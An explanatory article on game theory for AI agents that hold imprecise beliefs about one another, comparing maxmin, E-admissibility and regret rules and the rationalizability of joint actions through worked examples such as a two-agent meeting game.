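# Rational joint action by AI agents with imprecise beliefs about one another

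## What does it mean to justify a joint action with imprecise beliefs?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several parties do, applies to AI agents as well as to firms and bidders. An AI agent that must act before it learns what other agents have done needs some estimate of their behaviour. Standard game theory represents this estimate as a single probability for each thing the others might do, but the agent often has too little information to choose these probabilities. The theory of imprecise beliefs handles such cases by replacing each probability with a set of probabilities, and this changes which choices the agent can justify.

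### Agents, policies and joint actions

A game consists of agents, a set of actions open to each, and a payoff to each agent for every joint action, which is a combination of one action per agent. Economists such as Calford (2020), in *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents*, call a joint action an "action profile". Each agent's payoffs express its objective.

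A policy is a rule that specifies an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it may face. In a game played once, where each agent makes a single decision, a policy is one action or one set of probabilities. A working AI agent's policy is far larger, because training has to fix some response to every input the system could receive.

Here, an agent's "belief" means the probabilities that go into its decision rule, with no claim that the agent has a mental life. An action is a best reply to a belief if no other action does better under the agent's decision rule. Calford calls an action justifiable if it is a best reply to at least one belief the agent could hold. By extension, a joint action is justified when each agent's part in it is a best reply to that agent's own belief. These beliefs need not be true or agree with one another, so a joint action can be justified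 for every agent and still leave them all with nothing.

Agents from different developers are likely to know little about one another. Suppose one company's purchasing agent must coordinate with another company's delivery agent. The first company may not know what objective the second trained its agent on, or what instructions that agent's current user has given it. A record of past dealings is less useful than it seems if the second company has since replaced the model.

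A more general difficulty is that a learning agent's hypotheses may not include the true environment. A standard Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in, and revises these probabilities as observations arrive. The strongest guarantees for such agents assume that the prior includes the true environment or something close enough to it. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that this assumption is implausible in open-ended use, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex as it is. No prior that a computer can handle will include a full description of them, and an agent that updates a prior without a close enough match can become confidently wrong. Their alternative evaluates each choice by its worst case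 over a set of hypotheses. They have built it only as a proof of concept for small decision problems, so the paper supports their criticism more strongly than their solution.

### Risk, ambiguity and belief sets

Ambiguity is uncertainty that an agent cannot reduce to a single probability distribution, whereas risk is uncertainty with known probabilities. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the standard illustration, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, black and yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first makes red more likely than black and the second makes it less likely. These people seem to favour the bet whose odds they know. Later experiments have found the pattern in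 many subjects, though some found it less common than its fame suggests. Ellsberg lists the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent among the things likely to appear ambiguous.

A belief set, or credal set, is a set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible. For the urn, it contains every distribution that gives red a probability of one third and black a probability anywhere from zero to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact opinion and the committee as a whole represents the agent's belief. Theorists usually assume that the set is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes any weighted average of its members).

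If an agent with a range of probabilities uses the middle one, its action can depend on an arbitrary choice of number. Halpern and Leung (2012) give an example in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*. A delivery robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake has broken, which the client will tolerate; if they are fifteen feet high, ten have broken, which the client will not. Continuing is worth 10,000 if the stairs are ten feet high and −10,000 if they are fifteen, going back is worth 0 either way, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999. If the two heights are equally likely, checking has the highest expected payoff. But the robot should continue if the probability of the lower stairs is 0.51, and go back if it is 0.49. The robot's evidence gives it no reason to prefer any one of these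 three probabilities. The *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi, who called a determinate judgement in such a position "unwarranted and arbitrary".

Defenders of exact probabilities agree that a coin tossed a hundred times with balanced results differs from a coin nobody has tossed, even if both get a probability of one half. They say the difference is how far the next few tosses would move that probability. This accounts for the amount of evidence but doesn't explain why anyone should prefer to bet on the familiar coin, since the two bets have the same expected payoff today. The disagreement is about whether an agent *ought* to have that preference. Ellsberg's urn can't settle it, because his subjects' choices show only that many reflective people do have the preference.

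### The meeting game

A small game in Calford's paper shows how belief sets work when the uncertainty is about another agent. Two agents, Row and Column, have agreed to meet at place A or place B, but neither has a record of which. Row would rather meet at A and Column at B. Each agent can go to A, go to B, or give up some payoff to confirm the place with the other, which guarantees that they meet. Calford allows any payoff between 0 and 2 for confirming; here it is 1. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

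| | Column goes to A | Column goes to B | Column confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to A** | 6, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Row goes to B** | 0, 0 | 3, 6 | 2, 1 |
| **Row confirms** | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Row believes that Column goes to A with some probability p between 0.1 and 0.8, and otherwise goes to B. Row might believe this if it had two candidate policies for Column, one that picks A one time in ten and another that picks A eight times in ten, and no basis for assigning probabilities to them. Row also believes that its own choice has no effect on Column's.

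Going to A then has an expected payoff of 6p, going to B has 3(1 − p), and confirming has 1. If Row had a single value of p, it should go to A when p is above 1/3 and to B when p is below 1/3. The two places tie at p = 1/3, where each is worth 2, so confirming would never be best. But Row's range includes values on both sides of 1/3, so Row needs a rule for choosing with a set of probabilities.

### Three decision rules

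Under the **maxmin rule**, an agent chooses the action whose lowest expected payoff over the belief set is highest. Halpern and Leung credit the rule's axiomatic basis to Gilboa and Schmeidler. An action is **E-admissible** if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. In *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2007), Troffaes traces this idea to Good and Levi. Under **minimax regret**, which goes back to Niehans and Savage, an agent chooses the action whose largest shortfall from the best available action is smallest. Expected payoffs are linear in p, so checking the ends of the range, p = 0.1 and p = 0.8, is enough to find the worst cases.

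| Row's action | Lowest expected payoff | Best for some p in the range? | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (at p = 0.1) | Yes, from 1/3 up | 2.1 (at p = 0.1) |
| B | 0.6 (at p = 0.8) | Yes, up to 1/3 | 4.2 (at p = 0.8) |
| Confirm | 1 | No | 3.8 (at p = 0.8) |

Under maxmin, Row confirms. This choice is cautious but responds to evidence, because confirming is the unique maxmin choice only while the range extends below 1/6 and above 2/3. If Row learned enough to rule out every chance below 0.2, the lowest expected payoff of A would rise to 1.2 and Row would choose A. The usual complaint about maxmin is that it ignores everything except the bad end of the range. Here, Row gives up an action worth 4.8 at p = 0.8 to avoid getting 0.6 instead of 1.

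E-admissibility rules out confirming, the action that maxmin recommends. Row knows that some other action has a higher expected payoff, whatever Column's true chance of going to A, but doesn't know which. The two rules also disagree in Troffaes's example of a bet on a coin whose chance of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Of the six options, maxmin selects a safe one that pays 2.35 either way, yet no probability in that range makes it the best option. (Whether choosing at random could do better than the safe option is a separate question.) In favour of E-admissibility, Troffaes points out that it permits fewer options as beliefs become more definite, whereas maxmin usually selects one option even when the agent is completely ignorant. But E-admissibility often fails to settle on one action, and here it gives Row no way to choose between A and B.

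Regret measures how far an action's expected payoff falls short of the best action's under each distribution, and Row picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. At p = 0.1 the best action is B, worth 2.7, and A is worth 0.6, so A falls short by 2.1. At p = 0.8 the best action is A, worth 4.8, and B falls short by 4.2 and Confirm by 3.8. Row therefore goes to A. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses this measure. Halpern and Leung instead compare each action with the best one for each thing Column might actually do, then average the shortfalls under each distribution. The largest averages are 2.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.4 for Confirm, so Row still goes to A.

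Halpern and Leung stress that when actions are ranked by regret, the ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available. In the table, Confirm has less regret than B. If Row can no longer choose place A but its belief stays the same, the largest regret from B drops to 0.4, because confirming is then the only better action at p = 0.8. The largest regret from confirming is 1.7, so B now ranks above Confirm. An agent that follows this rule can thus reverse a preference because it has lost an option it was not going to take.

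Anyone who considers people's usual choices in Ellsberg's urn problem reasonable has some reason to prefer maxmin to the other two rules. Maxmin matches those choices. It favours betting on red over black, because red has a known chance of one third while black might have none. It also favours "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the first has a known chance of two thirds while the second might have only one third. Under minimax regret, each pair of bets is a tie. However, people's choices about urns are a weak basis for deciding how software should treat a business partner.

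### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

With a single prior, it makes no difference whether an agent fixes its whole policy in advance or chooses each action when the time comes, because the action the best policy prescribes after each observation is also best under the updated belief. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, call this dynamic consistency and note that maxmin and minimax regret over a set of priors do not generally have it. An agent that updates each prior in the set separately may find that its original policy prescribes an action it would now reject.

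The philosopher Adam Elga used a related case to object to belief sets. An agent with no idea of a coin's bias is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent that applies maxmin to each bet separately refuses both, since each could lose 10, and so misses a sure gain. Elga concluded that beliefs should be exact, arguing that no rule for imprecise beliefs could forbid refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later acknowledged in an erratum that some rules do forbid it. Maxmin itself does if the agent applies it to whole policies, because accepting both has a worst case of 5 and every other policy has a worst case of 0 or less. The example therefore counts against one way of using belief sets. It also means that, for an agent with several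 decisions to make, "maxmin" is an incomplete description unless we specify what the agent is choosing between.

### From separate choices to a joint action

Suppose Column's belief mirrors Row's, so that Column thinks Row will go to B with a probability between 0.1 and 0.8, and otherwise to A. The game is symmetric once the places swap roles, so Column's calculations are the same as Row's with A and B exchanged.

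If both agents follow maxmin, the joint action is (Confirm, Confirm) and each gets 1. If both minimize regret, Row goes to A, Column goes to B, and each gets 0. E-admissibility permits every pairing of A and B, so the agents may meet or miss each other. The agents could also follow different rules, which seems likely if different developers built them. A maxmin Row with a regret-minimizing Column produces (Confirm, B), where Row gets 1 and Column gets 2. Since payoffs and beliefs are the same in all these cases, predicting what such agents will do together, or judging whether they were justified, also requires knowing their decision rules.

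These payoffs do not establish that maxmin is the better rule for coordination. The example stipulates the beliefs, and Row's belief set gives zero probability to Column confirming, even though a Column that follows maxmin confirms. If Row had known this, it would have gone to either place and earned 2.

If Row tries to repair its belief by just adding "Column is sure to confirm" to the set as one more possibility, it goes on confirming. The lowest expected payoffs of A and B stay at 0.6, because adding a distribution can never raise a worst case. If Row instead becomes convinced that Column confirms with a chance of at least c, the lowest expected payoff of A or B becomes 0.6 + 1.4c. This passes 1 once c exceeds 2/7, and Row stops confirming. But Column can reason the same way about Row, and if it does, it stops confirming too, which removes Row's reason for the new belief. Each agent's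 belief therefore has to fit what the other could justify doing. Game theorists call actions that meet this demand at every level of such reasoning rationalizable.

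## Which joint actions survive when agents know only that the others are rational?

An action is rationalizable if an agent can justify it with a belief under which the other agents also play only rationalizable actions. A step-by-step procedure makes this seemingly circular definition exact. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) introduced the concept. Pearce asked how much anyone can infer about the outcome of a game from the players' rationality and information alone.

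### Repeated removal

Suppose for now that each agent has a precise belief, with one probability for each action the other might take, and maximizes its expected payoff. The procedure starts with every action of both agents. The first round removes each action that is not a best reply to any belief. A rational partner would not play those actions, so the second round allows only beliefs that give them zero probability, and removes any action that is no longer a best reply to any allowed belief. The rounds continue until one removes nothing. In a finite game, this takes finitely many rounds and leaves each agent at least one action. The remaining actions are called rationalizable.

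Each round relies on one more layer of knowledge. The first requires only that Row is rational, the second that Row knows Column is rational, and the third that Row knows that Column knows that Row is rational. The complete procedure assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that this chain never ends. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, credit Tan and Werlang, and Bernheim in a later paper, with formal proofs that the procedure and this assumption are equivalent. An agent never has to know the other's belief or predict its action correctly.

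Bernheim and Pearce differ on one detail. In Bernheim's version, a surviving action must do at least as well as every action the agent started with, while in Pearce's it need only do as well as the other survivors. Apt shows in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* that this can matter when the number of actions is infinite. Suppose two firms with no costs each set a price above 0 and up to 100, and the cheaper firm serves the whole market. A firm that is certain its rival will charge more than 50 should charge 50. If the rival charges 50 or less, no price is best, because the firm can always undercut by a smaller amount. So the first round leaves only the price 50. Pearce's version stops there. Bernheim's then removes 50 too, because 49 earns more against a rival charging 50, so no rational price remains. The two versions agree whenever every belief has a best reply in the original game,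 as in every finite game, including the meeting game.

### Pearce's lemma

Removing an action requires showing that no belief justifies it, and there are infinitely many beliefs to check. Pearce's lemma replaces this check with a comparison of payoffs. In a game between two agents, an action is never a best reply exactly when it is dominated, meaning that some other action, or some random mix of actions, earns strictly more whatever the other agent does.

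In the meeting game, suppose Row goes to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3. Row then earns an average of 1/3 × 6 = 2 if Column goes to A, 2/3 × 3 = 2 if Column goes to B, and 2 if Column confirms. Confirming earns Row only 1 whatever Column does, so this mix dominates confirming.

One direction of the lemma is easy to prove. A mix of A and B that earns more than Confirm in every case also earns more on average, under any belief. The mix's average payoff cannot exceed that of its better component, so under any belief either A or B earns more on average than Confirm. This holds even if Row never randomizes.

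The other direction uses the minimax theorem, von Neumann's result on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If no mix dominates an action, then for every mix the other agent could do something that makes the action at least as good as that mix. What the other agent would have to do may differ from mix to mix, but the minimax theorem guarantees that a single probability distribution over the other agent's actions makes the action at least as good as every mix. The action is therefore a best reply to that distribution. With three or more agents, the lemma still holds if an agent's belief may treat the others' actions as correlated.

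### Why failed meetings survive

The first round removes Confirm for both agents, and the second removes nothing. Row can still justify A if it thinks the probability that Column goes to A is above 1/3, and B if it thinks the probability is below 1/3. Column's position is the mirror image. Four joint actions therefore survive, namely (A, A), (B, B), (A, B) and (B, A). In the last two, the agents miss each other and get nothing.

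Rationalizability always produces a set of this kind, called a product set. If an action of Row's survives and an action of Column's survives, so does their combination. Row goes to A because it expects Column there, Column goes to B because it expects Row there, and no step in the procedure forces these expectations to agree. A Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is a combination of policies in which each agent's policy is a best reply to what the others *actually* do. This rules out (A, B), since either agent would have done better by going where the other went. But as Bernheim argued, rationality alone gives an agent no reason to choose its part of an equilibrium or to discard any rationalizable action. Two agents that know the whole payoff table, and have unlimited knowledge of each other's rationality, can still fail to meet.

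### Confirm returns

*Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium* (Epstein, 1997) uses the same procedure with other definitions of rationality. In the version closest to the agents considered here, each agent has a closed and convex belief set and follows the maxmin rule. An action survives a round if it is a best reply to some belief set in which every distribution gives zero probability to the actions already removed. Epstein also assumes that agents cannot randomize between actions.

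Confirm is justifiable under these assumptions. If Row's belief set contains every distribution over Column's going to A and going to B, the lowest expected payoff is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for Confirm. A and B remain justifiable because a belief set may contain just one distribution, and a maxmin agent with such a set behaves exactly like an agent with a precise belief. The same is true of Column, so no round eliminates any action and all nine joint actions survive.

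(Confirm, Confirm) survives, although each agent would regret confirming if it knew what the other was doing. Row's belief set gives no probability to Column's confirming. Rationalizability allows this because going to A and going to B are both things a rational Column might do, and Row can rule out some justifiable actions as long as it expects no unjustifiable ones.

Epstein derives a dominance test for this case too. Let *a\** be the action under test. Give every other action *a* two weights, α and β, so that the α's add up to 1 and so do the β's. Then *a\** is never a maxmin best reply exactly when some choice of weights satisfies

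Σₐ minⱼ [ αₐ · u(a, j) − βₐ · u(a\*, j) ] > 0,

where *u*(*a*, *j*) is the payoff from *a* when the other agent does *j*. The ordinary dominance test takes the minimum once, after adding up the whole mix. Here each action in the mix has its own worst case. For Confirm, going to A contributes −β for A, since A might pay 0, and going to B likewise contributes −β for B. The total is −1 whatever the weights, so Confirm passes. In the ordinary test B pays in exactly the case where A fails, so the mix is a hedge. An agent that must commit to one place has no such hedge. Whether it could get one by tossing a coin is a separate matter, on which Calford and the economists Chen and Luo have results.

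A belief set that contains every distribution represents complete ignorance. Epstein's version of the model also allows partial ignorance, so it can be used to find how much ignorance Confirm needs to survive. An agent gives weight 1 − ε to a benchmark distribution, and the remaining weight ε may go to any distribution. If ε is 0 the belief is precise, and if ε is 1 it is completely open. The benchmark most favourable to confirming puts Column at A with probability 1/3 and at B with probability 2/3. If Row holds this benchmark, A and B each have a lowest expected payoff of 2(1 − ε), which Confirm matches when ε reaches 1/2. Confirm therefore survives only if ε is at least 1/2. Below that level it is never a best reply, and only the original four joint actions survive.

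Epstein also considers an observer whose only assumption about how an agent handles uncertainty is that it prefers one action to another when the first has a better outcome in every case. Such an observer can rule out an action only if another *single* action always does better. This is the weakest of Epstein's tests, and Confirm also passes it.

All of these versions assume that agents completely disregard irrational play by others, which Epstein admits is open to criticism. He notes that this assumption often leads to counterintuitive or wrong predictions, and cites models in which agents give irrational actions a small weight. That might be more realistic for an agent whose partner may contain a software fault.

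### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

Maxmin is an extreme response to ambiguity. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, examine what happens when an agent's dislike of ambiguity increases by degrees. They use the smooth ambiguity criterion of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. The agent has a set of models of the other agent, each of which is a probability distribution over what the other might do, and it gives each model a weight. It calculates an action's expected payoff under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, takes the weighted average, and then reverses φ:

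V(a) = φ⁻¹ ( Σ μ(σ) · φ(expected payoff of a under σ) ),

where the sum runs over the models σ and μ(σ) is the weight on σ. If φ is a straight line, V is the ordinary expected payoff. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as payoffs rise, then a gain under one model does not make up for an equal loss under another, and the agent is averse to ambiguity. A more concave φ means more aversion.

Their main example has three actions, with these payoffs:

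| | Other agent plays left | Other agent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 |

The agent has two models: the other agent is certain to play left in one and right in the other. Let φ(x) = x^(1/θ), where θ = 1 means no aversion and larger values mean more. If the weight on left is μ, then Bottom is worth μ^θ, Top is worth (1 − μ)^θ and Middle is worth 1/3. Middle compares best with the other two actions when μ is 1/2, where Top and Bottom are each worth (1/2)^θ. This falls to 1/3 when θ = log₂ 3, or about 1.58. The agent can justify only Top and Bottom below that value, and all three actions at or above it. By the same calculation, Confirm becomes justifiable again in the meeting game when θ reaches about 2.04.

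Battigalli and colleagues prove that, in general, greater ambiguity aversion can add actions to the justifiable set but never removes any. Greater aversion makes risky actions less attractive, so fewer beliefs justify them, but extreme beliefs still do. In the example, with θ = 2, Bottom is a best reply only if the weight on left is at least 0.58, up from 0.5, but an agent that is nearly certain of left will still choose it, however averse it is. The actions that greater aversion adds are safe ones.

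The proof applies Pearce's lemma with models in place of the other agent's actions and φ-values in place of payoffs. If an action is justifiable, no mix dominates it in these terms, so for every mix there is a model under which the action's φ-value is at least the mix's average φ-value. Applying a further concave function to φ makes it more concave. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values, so the action still does at least as well as the mix under that model. No mix therefore dominates the action under the new φ, and by the lemma some set of weights makes it a best reply. Here too, the agents need not be able to play the mixes.

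In a game, one extra justifiable action can let many more joint actions survive. The working-paper version, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), *A note on comparative ambiguity aversion and justifiability*, extends the result to rationalizable actions and gives an example. The first agent has the payoffs in the table. The second gets 1 for playing left against Top or Bottom, 1 for playing right against Middle, and 0 otherwise. When θ is below 1.58, the procedure removes Middle, then right, which only Middle could justify, and then Top, so only (Bottom, left) survives. At 1.58, Middle becomes justifiable and all six joint actions survive. If an observer knows only an upper limit on the first agent's ambiguity aversion, it has to consider exactly the actions that are justifiable at that limit.

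### Maxmin does not continue the trend

As φ becomes more and more concave, V approaches the lowest expected payoff among the models with positive weight, which is a form of maxmin. But maxmin does not justify every action that the smooth criterion justifies. Battigalli and colleagues show this by adding a fourth action, which pays 2/7 against left and 6/7 against right.

An agent with no aversion and equal weights on the two models values this action at 4/7, Top and Bottom at 1/2 and Middle at 1/3. The new action is therefore justifiable for this agent and, by the general result, for every agent with a concave φ. Under the maxmin form, however, the new action is never best. Values then depend only on which models have positive weight, which leaves three cases. If only left has positive weight, Bottom is best, with a value of 1. If only right does, Top is best, also with a value of 1. If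 both do, Middle guarantees 1/3 and the new action only 2/7.

The counterexample depends on the agent having so few models. In Epstein's version of maxmin, a belief set may contain just one distribution, such as the one that gives left and right probability one half each, and that belief justifies the new action. Because such sets are allowed, Epstein's agents can always justify any action that an agent with a precise belief can. The maxmin rule can therefore add actions to the justifiable set or remove them, depending on which belief sets the agent may have.

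### Beliefs that do not add up

Another way to represent imprecise beliefs is to drop the requirement that probabilities add up. In *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Dominiak and Schipper (2021) let an agent assign each event any number from 0 to 1, requiring only that an event never get a smaller number than an event it includes. Row might give 1/6 to "Column goes to A", 1/3 to "Column goes to B", and 1 to "Column goes to one or the other". The first two numbers add up to 1/2 instead of 1, and the gap reflects ambiguity.

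Such an agent ranks actions by their Choquet expected payoff. It starts with an action's lowest possible payoff and adds each increase to the next possible payoff, multiplied by the number it assigns to the event that the payoff is at least that high. The payoff from going to A is at least 0 and rises to 6 if Column is there, so going to A is worth 0 + 6 × 1/6 = 1. Going to B is worth 0 + 3 × 1/3 = 1. Confirm is also worth 1, so it is a best reply, and with slightly smaller numbers for the two events it would be the only best reply. The numbers 1/6 and 1/3 sum to one half less than 1, and this shortfall is the same amount of ambiguity that Epstein's ε had to reach.

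Dominiak and Schipper provide a dominance test that avoids these sums. They extend the game so that the other agent can "play" any non-empty set of its actions, and each of one's own actions earns its lowest payoff against that set. An action is never a Choquet best reply exactly when some mix of actions dominates it in the extended game, and this equivalence holds in every round of the procedure. In the meeting game, the extension adds a column for the set {A, B}. Row earns 0 in that column by going to A, going to B or mixing the two, but earns 1 by choosing Confirm, so nothing dominates Confirm.

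In this framework an agent can also like ambiguity, in which case the numbers it assigns to separate events add up to more than 1. Ambiguity aversion can enlarge the rationalizable set, as the meeting game illustrates. A liking for ambiguity leaves the set the same as with ordinary probabilities, because an ambiguity-loving agent may still hold additive beliefs as a limiting case. The set shrinks only if a further condition forbids such beliefs, although the paper's abstract suggests that a liking for ambiguity is enough to shrink it.

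Suppose an agent can bet on left, bet on right, or accept a sure 2. Each bet yields 4 if correct and nothing otherwise. With ordinary probabilities, the sure 2 is a best reply only if the agent considers left and right equally likely, in which case it ties with both bets. If the numbers the agent assigns to left and right must instead add up to more than 1, at least one of them exceeds a half. The corresponding bet is then worth more than 2, so the agent can no longer justify taking the sure 2.

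Dominiak and Schipper themselves have doubts about this condition, because under ambiguity aversion it can leave an agent with no rationalizable action. In their example, one agent's only justifiable action guarantees it a payoff of 4. The other agent should then be certain that the first will take that action. But certainty is an additive belief, which the condition forbids, so the second agent has no permitted belief and hence no rationalizable action. An agent should be able to stop perceiving ambiguity once it has worked out what the other will do, and the condition prevents this.

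### How much can depend on a tie

The decision rules considered so far can also be compared within a single game. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) uses one in which Ida has four actions and Joe has two. The table lists each player's payoffs separately.

| Ida's action | Ida's payoff if Joe plays l | Ida's payoff if Joe plays r | Joe's payoff from l | Joe's payoff from r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
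| **u** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **m** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **d** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With precise beliefs, Ida should play u if her probability that Joe plays r is at most 4/7, and c if it is at least 4/7. Some mixes of u and c dominate m, and others dominate d. Joe does better with r than with l only if Ida plays d, so eliminating d also eliminates r. Ida is then certain that Joe will play l, so she plays u, and only (u, l) survives.

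If Ida and Joe follow maxmin, Ida can justify d. When her belief set contains every distribution over Joe's actions, u and m could give her 0, while c and d each guarantee her 1. Joe can then justify r by expecting Ida to choose d, and the procedure stops with six joint actions remaining.

If both minimize their largest expected regret, Ida can justify m but not d. Her best available payoff is 5 against l and 3 against r, so if the set again contains every distribution, her largest regret is 3 for u and m and 4 for c and d. Once d is eliminated, Joe has no reason to play r, and (u, l) is again the only survivor.

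| Rule | Ida's actions after the first round | Joint actions that survive to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | u, c | (u, l) |
| Maxmin | u, c, d | u, c or d with l or r |
| Minimax regret | u, m, c | (u, l) |

The maxmin result is more fragile than it looks in the table. Action c gives Ida the same payoff as d against l and a higher payoff against r, so it is never worse. She can choose d only when the two tie, which happens when her belief set includes the distribution in which Joe plays l with probability 1. If d's payoff against l were 0.99 instead of 1, or if Ida broke ties in favour of an action that is never worse, d would be eliminated. Then r would be eliminated too, leaving only (u, l) of the six joint actions. Under regret, m likewise survives the first round only because it ties with u. Anyone using rationalizability to predict what software agents will do would have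 to know how they break ties.

Galeazzi and Marti mainly study agents that are uncertain about each other's decision rules, and they build a formal structure that represents this uncertainty at every level. The example indicates how much this uncertainty can matter. If it is common knowledge only that Ida follows one of these three rules, Joe has to allow for all four of her actions, since maxmin can justify d and regret can justify m. He can then justify r by expecting d, so all eight joint actions survive.

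### Best under some distribution, or under every one

Agents that choose only E-admissible actions have the same rationalizable actions whether their beliefs are sets of distributions or single distributions. If an action is best under some distribution in a set, an agent with a precise belief could justify it with that distribution alone. The reverse holds because a single distribution also counts as a set. Confirm is therefore still not rationalizable.

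*Strategic Cautiousness as an Expression of Robustness to Ambiguity* (Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin, 2019) goes to the opposite extreme and counts agents as rational only if they choose an action that is a best reply to *every* distribution in the set. The purpose is to solve an old problem about cautious play. As Asheim and Dufwenberg point out, a rationalizable action can be weakly dominated: some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A cautious agent would avoid such an action in case the other agent does something unexpected. This caution requires giving some probability to every action the other could take, but an agent that reasons about the other's rationality must give some of those actions no probability.

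In the first example, Ann chooses T or D and Bob chooses L or R. Ann gets 1 from (T, L) or (D, R) and otherwise nothing. If Ann plays T, Bob gets 1 whatever he does. If she plays D, he gets 2 from L and 0 from R. L is never worse for Bob than R and sometimes better, so he plays L if he is cautious. Ann should then give R zero probability because she expects Bob to be cautious, but positive probability because she is cautious herself, and no single probability can satisfy both requirements.

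Suppose that Ann's set of beliefs includes both certainty of L and a distribution that gives L a probability of 3/4. T is best under both, so she plays T. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin show that this approach leads to repeatedly removing weakly dominated actions. Here that leaves only (T, L), whereas ordinary rationalizability keeps all four joint actions. For each round of removal, the agent needs a belief that gives positive probability to every action the other agent could still take.

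The drawback is that an agent may have no rational action. In the meeting game, for example, no action is best at every value in Row's original range of 0.1 to 0.8. Ziegler and Zuazo-Garin classify an agent in this position as not rational, which doesn't help Row decide where to go. Caution would not prevent missed meetings either, because neither A nor B is weakly dominated once Confirm has been eliminated.

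### Rationalizability without common knowledge

Common knowledge of rationality is a strong assumption for agents from different developers. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, derive rationalizability for agents with precise beliefs from two other assumptions. They consider rules that pick out a set of "plausible" actions for each agent, both in the full game and in every smaller game formed by removing actions. The first assumption is that no plausible action is dominated in the game being considered. This concerns each agent's own payoffs and requires no knowledge of the other's rationality. The second, inheritance, is that plausible actions remain plausible when implausible ones are removed.

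Together, these two assumptions imply that every plausible action is rationalizable. By the first assumption, no plausible action in the full game is dominated, so removing the dominated actions removes only implausible ones. By inheritance, the plausible actions are still plausible in the smaller game. The first assumption therefore applies to them again, and the argument repeats until no dominated actions are left. The rationalizable sets satisfy both assumptions and are the largest sets that do. Repeating the argument doesn't seem to require the ordinary dominance test, so a similar result may hold for Epstein's maxmin agents, although Brandl and Brandt do not claim one.

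Inheritance is still an assumption about what the agents share. On one interpretation, both understand that judgements of plausibility persist when implausible actions drop out. This is a weaker assumption than an endless chain of knowledge about rationality, but two developers who have never been in contact might not share even this understanding.

Brandl and Brandt then strengthen the first assumption by requiring a single belief to justify all of an agent's plausible actions. Under rationalizability, Row could justify A with one belief and B with another. With the stronger assumption, the plausible actions in almost all two-player games are those that the agents play with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium. The meeting game has three equilibria, so the plausible actions can be A for both agents, B for both agents, or both places for both agents. In the third case, Row's single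 belief is that Column goes to A with probability 1/3, which makes A and B equally good for Row. The assumptions do not determine which case holds, and the third still includes both joint actions in which the agents miss each other.

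## Can an agent escape ambiguity by choosing at random?

Epstein's maxmin agents can justify confirming because they must commit to one place. If Row may choose at random, it can hedge by going to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3, a mix that dominates Confirm. Confirm remains rationalizable unless Row can count on this hedge, in which case Confirm is eliminated again and ambiguity makes no difference to the rationalizable set.

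### Raiffa's coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa used this idea against Ellsberg in 1961. He asked people what they would pay to name a colour and win $100 if a ball drawn from an urn matched it. For an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, the answers clustered around $30. For an urn with unknown proportions, people typically offered much less. Raiffa then pointed out that they could choose the colour by flipping a fair coin. Their chance of winning would be one half whatever the urn contained, so the second urn should be worth at least as much as the first.

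Klibanoff (1996), in *Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games*, accepts Raiffa's argument but denies that it refutes Ellsberg. Raiffa's subjects could choose which colour to bet on, and so could choose by flipping a coin, whereas Ellsberg's compared bets on a fixed colour, such as red from one urn against red from the other. A maxmin agent can value the unknown urn as highly as the known one when it may choose the colour, and still prefer each fixed bet on the known urn to the same bet on the unknown urn.

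Klibanoff applies the maxmin rule to the mix as a whole, so an agent chooses the mix whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Suppose Row again believes that Column goes to A with a probability between 0.1 and 0.8. The hedge guarantees an average of 2, twice what Confirm guarantees. No other mix does as well, since more weight on A lowers the payoff at 0.1 and more weight on B lowers it at 0.8. Row therefore has a positive reason to randomize in these proportions, which an agent with a precise belief never has.

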